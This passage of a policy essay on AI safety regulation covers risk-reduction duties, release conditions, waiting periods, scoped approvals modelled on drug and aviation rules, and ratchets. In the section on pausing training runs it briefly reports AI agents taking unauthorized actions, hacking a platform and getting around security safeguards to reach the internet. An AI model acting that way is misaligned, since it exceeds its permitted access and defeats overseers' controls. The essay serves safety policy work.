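The developer often doesn't need a precise estimate of the probability. With a disproportion factor of 3, it has to adopt the $40 million safeguard if the yearly chance of the $10 billion loss is above about 0.27 percent. If credible estimates range from 0.5 to 2 percent, the developer has to adopt it whichever estimate is right. If they range from 0.1 to 1 percent, the result depends on which estimate is right, but the developer can't prove gross disproportion, so under the Edwards rule it should adopt the safeguard anyway.

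This reasoning becomes less useful as the uncertainty grows. If the chance could be anywhere from one in a million to one in ten, almost every safeguard is justified at the top of the range, and the duty becomes much the same as reducing risk as far as possible. The regulator then has to decide which estimates are credible. HSE expects companies to test how their conclusions change with their assumptions, and it doesn't accept a cost-benefit analysis as the only argument that a risk is ALARP. An AI regulator could also require every developer to have some safeguards, such as testing for dangerous capabilities, so that the uncertain calculations only affect any further safeguards.

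### When the developer does the calculation

Fraser and Bello y Villarino concede that commercial providers have an incentive to resolve uncertainty in whatever way lowers their costs. In the $40 million example, a developer could avoid the safeguard by estimating the yearly chance at 0.2 percent instead of 0.4, and nobody could easily prove it wrong. British companies also do their own calculations, but HSE can challenge them and a court can reject them. Most AI developers face no comparable check on their safety spending. Stelling and colleagues found that, under its framework, Google DeepMind considers how much its safeguards reduce risk but gives no quantified confidence level or safety margin, so an outsider couldn't redo the calculation.

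Relying on good practice avoids some of this, but the same few companies may decide what counts as good practice. Fraser and Bello y Villarino cite Google, which said in 2023 that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepts so that OpenAI would not outcompete it. HSE also doesn't treat a safeguard as good practice just because a few careful companies use it. A regulator would therefore have to decide for itself which practices are good enough, and set the disproportion factor and the value of major losses. Developers would still estimate costs and probabilities, but they should publish those estimates along with the options they rejected, except for details that would help an attacker.

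Even an established factor can be challenged. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), a government-commissioned taskforce's report on British nuclear regulation, recommended replacing gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate. *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025), by a lawyer whose firm had proposed almost the same wording, cites a 2011 judgment in the UK's highest court that called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the law. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* adds that Edwards was a personal-injury claim from before the 1974 Act.

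In the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), ministers agreed that the nuclear industry had taken ALARP too far. They pointed to a radiation target for the public of 0.02 millisieverts, when the average person in Britain receives 2.6 a year from all sources. They planned to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation by the end of 2026, and to let the nuclear regulator consider economic growth, climate and national security. The complaint suggests that the duty can force companies to spend a lot on safety, perhaps too much. AI developers would have similar reasons to lobby for a lower factor. In the $40 million example, lowering the factor from 3 to just under 2 would let the developer reject the safeguard and double the risk.

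## Making new safeguards carry limits on release and pace

When a developer finishes a better safeguard, it often has a stronger model waiting, and the safeguard becomes the main argument for releasing that model. A risk ceiling or a duty to reduce risk may restrict the release, but neither specifies in advance what the safeguard can justify. The developer can do so by attaching a condition when it adopts the safeguard. For example, it might introduce a misuse filter and promise that, for the next year, it will not cite the filter as a reason to give the model more tools. Part of the filter's benefit then has to remain as lower risk.

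| Condition | What the developer promises | What happens to the safety gain |
|---|---|---|
| Test | No release until the safeguard meets a set standard | Each use is safer, but use can grow freely after release |
| Staged access | Only some types of user get the model or its most dangerous abilities | Most of the gain lasts while only the least dangerous users have access, and it shrinks as access widens |
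| Waiting period | Nobody uses or builds on the stronger model for a fixed time | The whole gain lasts until the wait ends |

A waiting period achieves little if the developer will go ahead whatever it learns, so the wait should end with a test.

### An illustrative rule for sharing the gain

None of these conditions fixes how much of the gain to keep. A simple rule could do so. It is an illustration, not an existing policy. If a safeguard cuts the risk per use by a factor r, exposure may grow by at most a factor of

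r^a

where a is less than 1. Total risk then falls to r^a ÷ r of its earlier level. The table shows the result for a safeguard that cuts risk per use tenfold, if the developer expands as far as the rule allows.

| a | Growth in exposure | Total risk afterwards | Offset fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 10% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 32% | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 6.3 times | 63% | 0.59 |
| 1 | 10 times | 100% | 1 |

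The value of *a* determines how much of the benefit goes to lower risk and how much to wider use. A low value also protects against overestimating the safeguard. At *a* = 0.5, a safeguard that supposedly cuts risk tenfold only has to cut it by a factor of 3.2 to keep total risk from rising. At *a* = 1, any overestimate raises total risk.

The exponent also removes a reason to delay safeguards so they can be introduced together. If the rule instead let developers use up half of each risk reduction, exposure could grow 5.5-fold after one safeguard that cuts risk tenfold, but only 4.3-fold after two smaller ones with the same combined effect. With the exponent, the limit is 3.2-fold either way.

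When the safeguard comes with a stronger model, r has to account for the model's extra danger. If the safeguard cuts risk tenfold but the new model is five times as dangerous per use, r is only 2, and exposure may grow to 1.4 times its old level. If the new model is twice as dangerous per use even with the safeguard, r is 0.5. The formula would then let the developer cut exposure to only 71 percent of its old level, and total risk would rise by 41 percent. In that case, the rule should require exposure to fall by at least half.

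### Holding back release until safeguards pass a test

In spring 2026, Anthropic previewed Mythos, a class of models unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It made wider access depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). In June it released Fable 5, a more restricted version, to the public. The condition delayed general release by about two months, and Anthropic charged twice as much for Fable 5 as for its Opus models.

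Anthropic judged the safeguards sufficient, and people close to the matter told The Irish Times that US government agencies had tested and approved Fable days before its release (*Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, 2026). Within a week of the release, the government blocked foreigners' access and Anthropic suspended the models. Anthropic later added safeguards and restored access in stages, after the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some US organizations on June 26. A release condition should therefore specify what new evidence would overturn a finding that the safeguards are sufficient, and who would act on that evidence.

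CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models. In November, the company had found that its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, were below the standard that more capable models need. The pause delayed some launches. If the classifiers improve, the pause does more than postpone the same release. But Anthropic sets the standard and decides when it has met it, and this requirement doesn't limit how widely people use the models after release.

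Amodei also wants a law that could stop a company from training or deploying a model above a set level of capability "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". He prefers this to a cap on the computing power that companies spend on AI research, because such a law rewards them for building safer technology. The incentive is valuable, but "corresponding" may be too weak. If danger can grow in step with safety, developers can use up the whole safety gain, as they can when a = 1. The law would have to require safety to improve faster than danger grows.

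Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, prefers the cap. He supports giving the government power to block models, but thinks contested judgments are unavoidable given the state of risk assessment. A fixed cap needs fewer such judgments and doesn't loosen when a company announces a better safeguard, but it also gives the company less reason to develop better safeguards.

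### Giving different users different access

Anthropic gave the early Mythos preview to about 150 organizations in April, through a program called Project Glasswing. Those organizations have since reported more than 10,000 critical security flaws in their own systems, according to TechSpot. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public but limited Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, plus selected biology researchers.

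Staged access, unlike a simple delay, can make a later general release safer, because attackers who get a similar model can't exploit flaws that defenders fixed during the early stage. Staged access was therefore probably the most useful condition Anthropic applied in 2026. The company gave up sales of the less restricted model to most customers, although it could still sell them Fable.

Anthropic decides who qualifies for access, in coordination with US agencies. In June it was planning a more standardized program for vetted users but had no clear timeline, so access could widen for commercial reasons. Under a stronger commitment, the next group would get access only after the early users had met a stated goal, such as fixing a given share of the flaws they found.

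### Delaying the next training run

Anthropic's six-week delay applies to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company moved the start from November to January at the earliest. Amodei called this "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

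The delay does little to slow AI progress. Lifland's modeling suggests that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic hasn't stopped its research, so it can start the January run with better methods than it had in November.

The delay looks better as time for safety work. Amodei says the delay helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself*, 2026). Nolan adds that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and is moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders from its model-building teams. If those people stay in that work, the reassignments will probably matter more than the six-week delay.

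Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Outside evaluators now have employee-like access, so they may be able to see the evidence, but the company decides what counts as satisfactory. Anthropic could make the condition firmer by listing the security and alignment measures that must be in place before training starts.

Pauses that follow an incident are often easier to judge, because the company has a particular fault to repair. In summer 2026, after Claude took unauthorized actions, Anthropic paused some training environments to add real-time monitoring and strengthen the barriers around them. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning at OpenAI, after its agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges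 AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training again in September, when an internal model got around security safeguards and gained internet access. An outsider with access can check whether the monitoring is running or the security gap is closed, but these pauses came only after the safeguards had failed.

### Waiting before a model helps to build the next one

A developer can withhold a model from customers and still use it to design a stronger one. If each model speeds up work on its successor, a process AI researchers call recursive self-improvement, capabilities may grow faster than people can test them.

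To address this problem, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says it may grow longer. His proposed law would start with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could increase substantially.

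The table gives median delays from Lifland and a separate estimate from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). Both used a model of how quickly AI could speed up its own development from the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, so their rough agreement isn't independent confirmation.

| Wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
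|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later, for a 60-day wait |

The waits add up over several generations of models, but the total delay is less than their sum. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, multiplies 14 days by six generations to get 84 days, generously assuming that all progress stops during each wait. Gould and Bostock's figure is less than half that because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

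Anthropic gives up very little with a 14-day wait, and might give up nothing if testing a new model takes that long anyway. The wait still has some value as practice, since the company will have to work out which internal uses count as capability research. Writing code for an experiment clearly counts, but the answer is less clear-cut for a general programming tool or a batch of training data.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) avoids most of these judgments by proposing a waiting period that blocks all internal use except safety testing. The waiting period would start on the date the developer sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights. It would be 10 days at first and could rise to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early to deal with a specific incident.

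Under this proposal, the developer could keep training the model during the wait. A ban on further training would give the developer a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. Improvements in method would also accumulate during a ban, so the next model might be a bigger jump. The trade-off is that a wait that permits training slows progress less.

### Disagreement over the length of the wait

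The case for waiting depends on what people do with the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to advance alignment. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would provide about a third of a year. A much stricter option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would allow only AI systems trained at least nine months earlier to assist with AI research.

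Häggström objects that Anthropic won't adopt even its own proposed legal minimum unless competitors do too. He thinks a company that may be on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay. Lifland welcomes the waiting periods but thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slower development, and probably an international agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls even the safety standards Anthropic wants others to copy "woefully inadequate" and so doubts they justify its part in the race.

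The opposite worry is that rivals will use the time to catch up. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and Anthropic has argued that democracies shouldn't make it easier for China's Communist Party to close the gap. The day before Anthropic announced its wait, Google DeepMind attributed a leap in its Gemini model to self-improvement.

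This objection is weak against a 14-day wait but stronger against a long wait that only some developers observe. Parekh reports Amodei's view that US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If Chinese developers continued at full speed, a 126-day delay could use up about 35 to 70 percent of that lead. However, Amodei and Mowshowitz argue that the US can slow China by other means, such as tighter chip export controls.

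Waiting also delays benefits such as new medicines. IFP, a think tank, therefore proposes acting only if automated AI research crosses a risk threshold. Companies would then have an incentive to move computing power and staff to other work, such as new applications of existing AI. That would reduce the commercial cost of slowing down, but wider use of existing models also increases exposure, so that use would still need a limit.

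### Signs that a condition is failing

A developer can meet a condition by reinterpreting it. Anthropic's wait applies to a model that "advances the frontier", and Amodei's proposed law applies to one with "significantly greater" capabilities. If a company releases ten models, each 5 percent better than the last, it may argue that none qualifies, even though the tenth is 63 percent better than the model it started from. annawang's proposal deals with this by comparing each version with the last model that completed its wait.

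Forecasts also leave room for redefinition. In August Anthropic estimated that AI progress had sped up by less than the doubling in its threshold for automated research, while METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures. In November Anthropic decided that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that the public can't assess that decision because some of the forecasts remain confidential. Using forecasts led to an earlier warning in this case, but a company could also use them to decide that a release condition no longer applies.

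Tests can get easier as well. A developer might drop the hardest cases, hire less skilled attackers or train its filter on the test questions. To detect this, an evaluator can keep an old version of the test and run it alongside each new one. The evaluator should be suspicious if the filter's score improves but outsiders still break the filter as often as before.

Finally, internal use can grow while the developer holds back release. In August Anthropic reported that its staff used an unreleased model, Model 2, "heavily" for coding, data generation and agentic work, and that the company had no plans to release it. An analyst told Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), that a company that kept going internally while others slowed down would probably reach human-level AI first. Holding back release protects the public from misuse by customers,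 but it doesn't prevent the model from escaping control or speeding up work on its successor.

Anthropic has since delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring and controls, showing that it can restrict internal use. A release condition should make such restrictions routine and count employees' use as exposure. The developer would then report how many internal tasks the model performs, what permissions it has and how much of the company's AI research depends on it.

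## Requiring fresh approval when a system's use expands

Conditions on a release do little about what happens afterwards, when customers connect the model to more tools or stop reviewing its work. One remedy is to approve a system only for a stated operating scope, meaning the uses, users, tools and degree of autonomy for which someone assessed it as safe. The approval doesn't apply outside that scope until the developer makes the safety case again. A regulator could give the approval, or the developer's own safety staff could where no law requires approval.

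Suppose a coding model makes a serious mistake in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, and human reviewers catch 95 percent of those mistakes, so 1 task in 20,000 causes harm. A new version makes a tenth as many mistakes, which should reduce harm to 1 task in 200,000 if reviewers catch the same share. Customers respond by dropping the reviewers, so 1 task in 10,000 now causes harm, twice the original rate. The offset fraction is 2.1. If the approval had specified human review, customers would have had to keep their reviewers until someone assessed the model without them. The assessor might accept a rate of 1 in 10,000 for a company's internal website but not for hospital software.

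### Medicines and off-label use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a medicine for a specific indication, such as depression in adults, rather than for general use. A side effect that patients would accept from a cancer drug may be unacceptable in a sleeping pill, so a drug that is safe enough for one purpose may not be safe enough for another.

To add an indication, the manufacturer first tests the drug on people with the new condition, then submits the results and a proposed label to the FDA. It can reuse its data on manufacturing and much of its basic safety data, but it needs substantial evidence that the drug works for the new purpose. The FDA traditionally required two well-controlled trials, though it often accepts one with supporting evidence. It then weighs the benefits and risks for the new group of patients. The company may not promote the drug for the new use until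 the FDA approves that use. In 2009 Pfizer agreed to pay $2.3 billion to settle a case that included its promotion of the painkiller Bextra for uses and doses that the FDA had declined to approve because of safety concerns.

The restriction applies to the manufacturer, not to doctors, who may prescribe an approved drug for any purpose. According to *Patient-reported Outcomes as a Source of Evidence in Off-Label Prescribing*, about 21 percent of US prescriptions are for such "off-label" uses, and 73 percent of those (about 15 percent of all prescriptions) lack scientific evidence. These estimates come from prescriptions written in 2001, but off-label use is still common. In *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending*, Kadiyala, Chenoweth and Watanabe (2025) report that Americans filled about 24 million prescriptions in 2019 for trazodone, which the FDA approved for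 depression in 1981. At least 85 percent of them were off-label, for conditions such as insomnia and anxiety.

Much off-label use is good medicine. *Influence of data disclosures on physician decisions about off-label uses* cites estimates that 50 to 75 percent of cancer therapies are off-label. It also cites a large study in which 62 percent of children's outpatient visits led to an off-label prescription. Companies run few trials in children, so a doctor who kept to the label would often have nothing to prescribe. *Mapping the therapeutic versatility of WHO essential medicines* found documented off-label uses for 60 percent of the 486 essential medicines it examined.

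A middle course is to allow off-label use but require evidence for it. A 2021 Chinese law does this and also requires the patient's consent. *Off-label drug use in China after the Physician Law (2021)* reports that in one hospital's obstetrics department, the share of inpatients' off-label drug use without sufficient evidence fell from 30 percent before the law to 9 percent after it. Because this only compares one department before and after the law, other changes at the hospital may explain part of the fall.

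An AI approval that restricted only the developer's marketing would have the same gap, because customers would find the new uses themselves. But a developer that runs a model on its own servers has more control than a drug company, which can't see what happens to a pill after a pharmacy sells it. The developer can see which tools customers connect and how long the model works alone, and it can block uses the approval doesn't cover.

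### Longer flights over water

Airlines have earned permission to fly longer routes through experience. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008) explains that a twin-engine airliner needs special permission to fly more than 60 minutes from a suitable airport, because if one engine failed it would have to reach an airport on the other. In 1985 the FAA began to allow longer routes under a program that it monitored closely. Boeing's *ETOPS* (2018) shows a standard limit of 120 minutes at first, with an option of 180 minutes from 1988.

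The permission depends on how often engines shut down in flight. Under FAA's *Appendix K*, an airplane-engine combination can normally qualify for 120 minutes if its world fleet has had no more than 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours over the past 12 months. For 180 minutes the limit is 0.02, according to Defense Daily, which put the fleet's actual rate at about 0.01.

Suppose one engine fails at the farthest permitted point. If engine failures are independent, the chance that the second engine also fails on the way to the airport is about 1 in 10,000 for a two-hour flight at the first shutdown rate, and 1 in 17,000 for a three-hour flight at the second. Passengers kept part of the safety gain because the permitted time grew 1.5-fold while the required shutdown rate fell 2.5-fold. Under the previous section's illustrative rule, which lets exposure grow by a factor of r^a, this corresponds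 to an *a* of about 0.44.

The scheme works partly because regulators count engine shutdowns, which are common enough to measure, instead of waiting for crashes. The 12-month average also means that an airplane's good early record eventually stops counting. An AI developer could copy both features by tracking, for example, how often humans had to stop an agent mid-task over the past 12 months.

### Changing an approved aircraft

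The FAA approves an aircraft's design by issuing a type certificate. A manufacturer that changes the design can apply to amend the old certificate instead of getting a new one. By 2000, manufacturers were producing fewer completely new designs and more old ones with many changes, so the FAA tightened the rules (FAA, 2000). According to the FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013), incremental changes had "accumulated into significant differences from the original product".

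The current rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 21.101 Designation of applicable regulations*, requires the changed parts and everything they affect to meet the standards in force when the manufacturer applies. The manufacturer may use older standards if the change isn't "significant", or if the newer ones would be impractical or add little safety. A change is automatically significant if it alters the general configuration or the principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certificate no longer hold. The FAA must consider earlier changes along with the new one. If a change is so extensive that almost the whole design needs checking again, the manufacturer must apply for a new certificate.

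### How the 737 MAX stretched an old approval

Boeing's 737 MAX was the 12th derivative of an airplane that the FAA certified in 1967. According to the House Transportation Committee's report on the MAX, the application listed 201 significant changes from the previous generation. In July 2012 the FAA found that the MAX as a whole was a significant change, so the latest standards applied unless Boeing obtained an exception. One of those standards would have required a modern crew-alerting system, which helps pilots prioritize when several things fail at once. Boeing staff planned in an internal presentation to argue that adding the system was impractical because the safety improvement didn't justify the cost, and the FAA granted the exception.

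A seemingly minor change to MCAS, flight-control software that pushed the plane's nose down in certain conditions, contributed to both crashes. Boeing designed MCAS for high-speed turns, then in 2016 extended it to lower speeds and made it more powerful. According to the committee, Boeing didn't reevaluate the system or analyze possible failures after the redesign. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020) adds that Boeing sent the FAA no documents detailing the change. The FAA officials who let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual learned of the redesign only after the first crash.

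Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond within about four seconds was doubtful long before the redesign. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and described the result as catastrophic.

Reviewers also missed a part that hadn't changed from earlier 737s, the sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The new MCAS software didn't affect the sensor, so the sensor fell outside a review of "the change and areas affected by the change". But MCAS relied on it, and a faulty reading could now make the software push the nose down. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from ten aviation authorities and NASA, recommended that reviewers also examine whatever affects a change. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed-product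 rule, which worked for individual changes but didn't adequately address their cumulative effects. The guidance on when a design needs a new certificate also focused on large structural changes and didn't count software.

The same thing could easily happen with AI. A company's customer database may contain occasional errors, which do little harm while an employee reads each entry before acting on it. If an AI agent starts issuing refunds from the same database, the errors become dangerous even though nobody has changed the database. A fresh assessment should therefore cover the whole system the model works in.

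Boeing also had a financial reason to present the MAX as the same airplane. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous model. Southwest had 200 firm orders and an option on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. Any approval rule that makes it expensive for a product to be classified as new gives companies a similar motive.

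People still disagree about whether a new certificate would have helped. A special committee of the US Department of Transportation asked a range of experts, who consistently said that a new certificate would not have made the scrutiny more rigorous or the airplane safer. A Boeing engineer who worked on the MAX called that conclusion "utterly incorrect", because a new certificate would have required modern safety features such as better crew alerts. The engineer is probably right about the alerts. But a new certificate wouldn't have solved the problem with MCAS if Boeing had still redesigned it late without properly informing the FAA. A rule that voided the earlier assessment as soon as Boeing gave the software more power would have been a more useful safeguard.

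Reform has been slow. In 2021 the Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, recommended updating the changed-product rule. More than seven years after the second crash, an advisory committee was still proposing definitions of the rule's key terms in FAA's *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report* (2026).

### Precedents for changing AI systems

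The FDA lets makers of AI medical devices get approval for future changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* lists what the plan should contain: the intended modifications, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. Once the FDA approves the plan, the maker can introduce the changes it covers without a new marketing application, as Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains. For example, a plan might allow a company to retrain software that detects fractures in X-rays whenever the company has enough new images, if the new version misses no more fractures than the old one on a fixed test. Using the software to look for tumors would be a new purpose and need a separate application.

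This approach suits frequent technical updates because the FDA judges the method once and the company applies it many times. It works less well for behavioral offsetting because a test on stored X-rays can't detect whether radiologists have stopped looking at the images themselves. A plan should therefore also set limits on how people use the device.

Engineers define an operational design domain for automated vehicles, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is meant to drive. Mercedes-Benz needed new approval in Germany to raise the top speed of its Drive Pilot system from 60 to 95 kilometers per hour. A car can enforce such limits by preventing the system from being switched on outside them. Without enforcement, drivers can use the system outside its domain, as happened in a fatal 2016 Tesla crash on a type of road for which the company hadn't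 designed Autopilot. US investigators then recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to suitable conditions.

The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment when a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, undergoes a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A customer who makes such a change takes on the provider's duties. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider specified and assessed in advance don't count as substantial modifications, as with the FDA's plans.

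General-purpose models come under different rules. Under the EU's code of practice, the duty to update safety reports depends on whether a change counts as "material". The European Commission's 2025 guidelines set a numerical threshold for companies that modify somebody else's model. A company normally becomes the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This threshold is easy to apply but is a poor measure of danger, because fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data) can remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of that computing power.

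### Triggers for general-purpose AI

A regulator can't approve a general-purpose model topic by topic, since people will ask it about almost anything. It can more easily define the scope of an approval by what the model can do, who uses it and how closely people supervise it. It could also copy drug regulators in the EU and UK, which let manufacturers make minor changes after notifying them but require approval before major ones. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) suggests a similar process for modified models.

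The table applies the two levels to six kinds of expansion. The thresholds are illustrative starting points and don't come from an existing rule.

| Expansion | Notice is enough | New approval needed first |
|---|---|---|
| New tools | Another source that the model can only read | The first tool of its kind that can spend money, alter records, run code online or control equipment |
| Longer unsupervised tasks | Up to twice the longest task assessed | More than twice as long, or removal of a human approval step |
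| New class of user | More users of a kind already assessed | First access for the public, children or staff in safety-critical jobs |
| Higher volume | Twice the assessed volume | Five times the assessed volume, or a rise that would take estimated risk above the ceiling |
| Fine-tuning by others | Training on specialist data that leaves test results within the assessed range | Any weakening of safeguards, or a higher score on tests of dangerous abilities |
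| Use in the developer's own research | More coding and analysis that staff review | First permission to start training runs or change safety tests without human approval |

The number of tools matters less than the worst thing the model can do with them. Adding a tenth search engine creates little risk, but connecting the model to a bank account allows losses that are hard to reverse. If a new tool lets the model take actions that the original assessment did not cover, previous use cannot show that the model will take those actions safely.

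A model's good record on shorter tasks provides some evidence about how it will perform on longer ones. If it completes 30,000 two-hour tasks without a serious failure, we can be 95 percent confident that it fails seriously in fewer than 1 in 10,000 such tasks. But the failure rate may be higher on longer tasks, because the model has more time to lose track of its instructions or build on an early mistake. The developer would therefore need to run supervised trials at the new length before removing the supervision.

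New users can change the risk even if the model stays the same. Experienced programmers may notice an error that beginners would accept, and identity checks may keep out criminals who would get in once anyone can sign up. An assessment for a new group of users should include people from that group.

Volume is the easiest trigger to measure. If use grows tenfold a year, a fivefold threshold requires a new approval about every eight months, and a twofold threshold about every four. The right threshold depends on how far the model is below its risk limit. A system whose estimated risk is a hundredth of the limit can grow a lot before it needs another review, but one at half the limit would exceed it if its use tripled.

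Fine-tuning is harder to handle because so many people do it. Williams and colleagues would regulate only people who modify an already regulated model and either knowingly weaken its safeguards significantly or have other reason to think the result could be unacceptably dangerous. These people would have to register, then show either that the original safety case still holds or that they have dealt with the added risk. A developer that hosts customers' fine-tuned versions could make this much easier by running the same safety tests on each version before deploying it. Nobody can count on such a check when the weights are downloadable, so the original assessment has to cover the versions others are likely to make.

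The trigger for internal research fills a gap left by rules that apply only to products. A waiting period delays a model's first use in research, but afterwards staff may gradually give the model more authority. A model that starts by suggesting experiments could end up choosing them, running them and deciding whether its successor has passed a safety test, without ever being released to customers.

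### The cost of constant re-approval

AI developers change their products far more often than aircraft manufacturers do. Suppose a developer makes 50 changes a year and a full assessment takes three weeks. Assessing every change would take 150 weeks of work, or about three teams working continuously. If 40 changes fall within a plan that the approver accepted in advance and seven need only a notice, assessing the remaining three takes nine weeks. The approver should audit some of the 47 changes that skip full assessment, since the developer will be tempted to classify difficult changes that way.

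Re-approval can also discourage safety improvements. The FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2024), from a committee of mostly industry members, warns that badly chosen limits could keep practical safety enhancements out of existing aircraft when a new certificate isn't viable, such as more powerful engines that help a small airplane climb over obstacles. The members had a commercial interest in fewer reviews, but the concern is reasonable. If a developer must complete a three-week assessment before repairing a misuse filter, customers will use the faulty filter for three more weeks.

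A repair that only strengthens a safeguard should therefore require notice but not approval. The exemption should cover only the repair, not what the developer does because of it. If the developer repairs a filter and then opens the model to the public, the wider access still needs approval. Otherwise the exemption would allow the response that causes offsetting.

A pending application shouldn't interrupt the approved use either. The model can continue within its old scope while the approver considers the new one, so during a delay the developer loses the extra business but existing customers keep their service. This also makes it easier for the approver to refuse.

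### Splitting a change into small steps

A developer can avoid review by expanding in steps that each stay below the threshold. The 2024 committee's proposed test for airliners shows one way to count such steps together. A design would need a new certificate if it crossed at least three of five thresholds, such as a thrust or weight change of more than 45 percent, a major change in physical layout, or an accumulation of changes across critical systems. An international group of regulators had proposed measuring these changes from a fixed reference design, which a manufacturer could update only with a version that met every current standard without exceptions. The committee generally disliked having a separate reference, but if there had to be one, it wanted to allow exceptions where a newer version still met the safety objectives of the current standards.

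The regulators' stricter version would suit AI better. Each expansion should be measured against the last version and scope that passed a full assessment, and a notice alone should never reset that baseline. A developer that wants a new baseline can have the whole system assessed again.

Separate thresholds can also be avoided through several modest increases, because the increases multiply. Suppose a developer gains 1.8 times as many users, each user assigns 1.8 times as many tasks, and each task runs unsupervised for 1.8 times as long. None of these has doubled, but the model now works 5.8 times as many unsupervised hours. The committee's test could miss this, since it counts only characteristics that have crossed their own thresholds. An AI rule should therefore also limit the combined total, for example by requiring a new approval once unsupervised hours reach five times the assessed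 level.

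## Stopping commitments from being loosened later

A developer can win approval for wider use and then weaken the safeguards, or the policy that requires them. A ratchet is a rule that lets safety requirements tighten but not loosen. In the simplest version, each level of safety a developer demonstrates becomes the new minimum for that developer. If its misuse filter blocks 98 percent of dangerous requests this year, it has to block at least 98 percent next year, even if the original minimum was only 95.

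A ratchet can also stop developers from using up a safety gain under a risk ceiling. The developer at a ceiling of 0.5 serious failures a year, for example, cuts its failure rate tenfold and then grows tenfold. A full ratchet would lower the ceiling to 0.05, which would keep the whole gain but leave the developer no room to grow and so little reason to build the safeguard. Lowering the ceiling to 0.16 instead would let use grow 3.2-fold and still keep about three quarters of the gain.

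### What to lock, and how firmly

| What the rule locks | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An outcome | No more misuse incidents a year than before | Chance affects the count, and the worst harms are too rare to count |
| A specific control | Two people must approve any copying of the model's weights | The control can go out of date, and use can grow while it stays in place |
| A procedure | The company must test each new model and publish the results | The company can follow the procedure and accept a worse result |

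Locking an outcome works best against offsetting because it also covers growth in use. But the limit shouldn't be based on one lucky year. A company that expects 10 independent incidents a year has about a 1 in 5 chance of having 7 or fewer. If 7 then became the limit, the company would have a 78 percent chance of exceeding it the next year with identical safeguards. Basing the limit on an average over several years avoids most of this problem.

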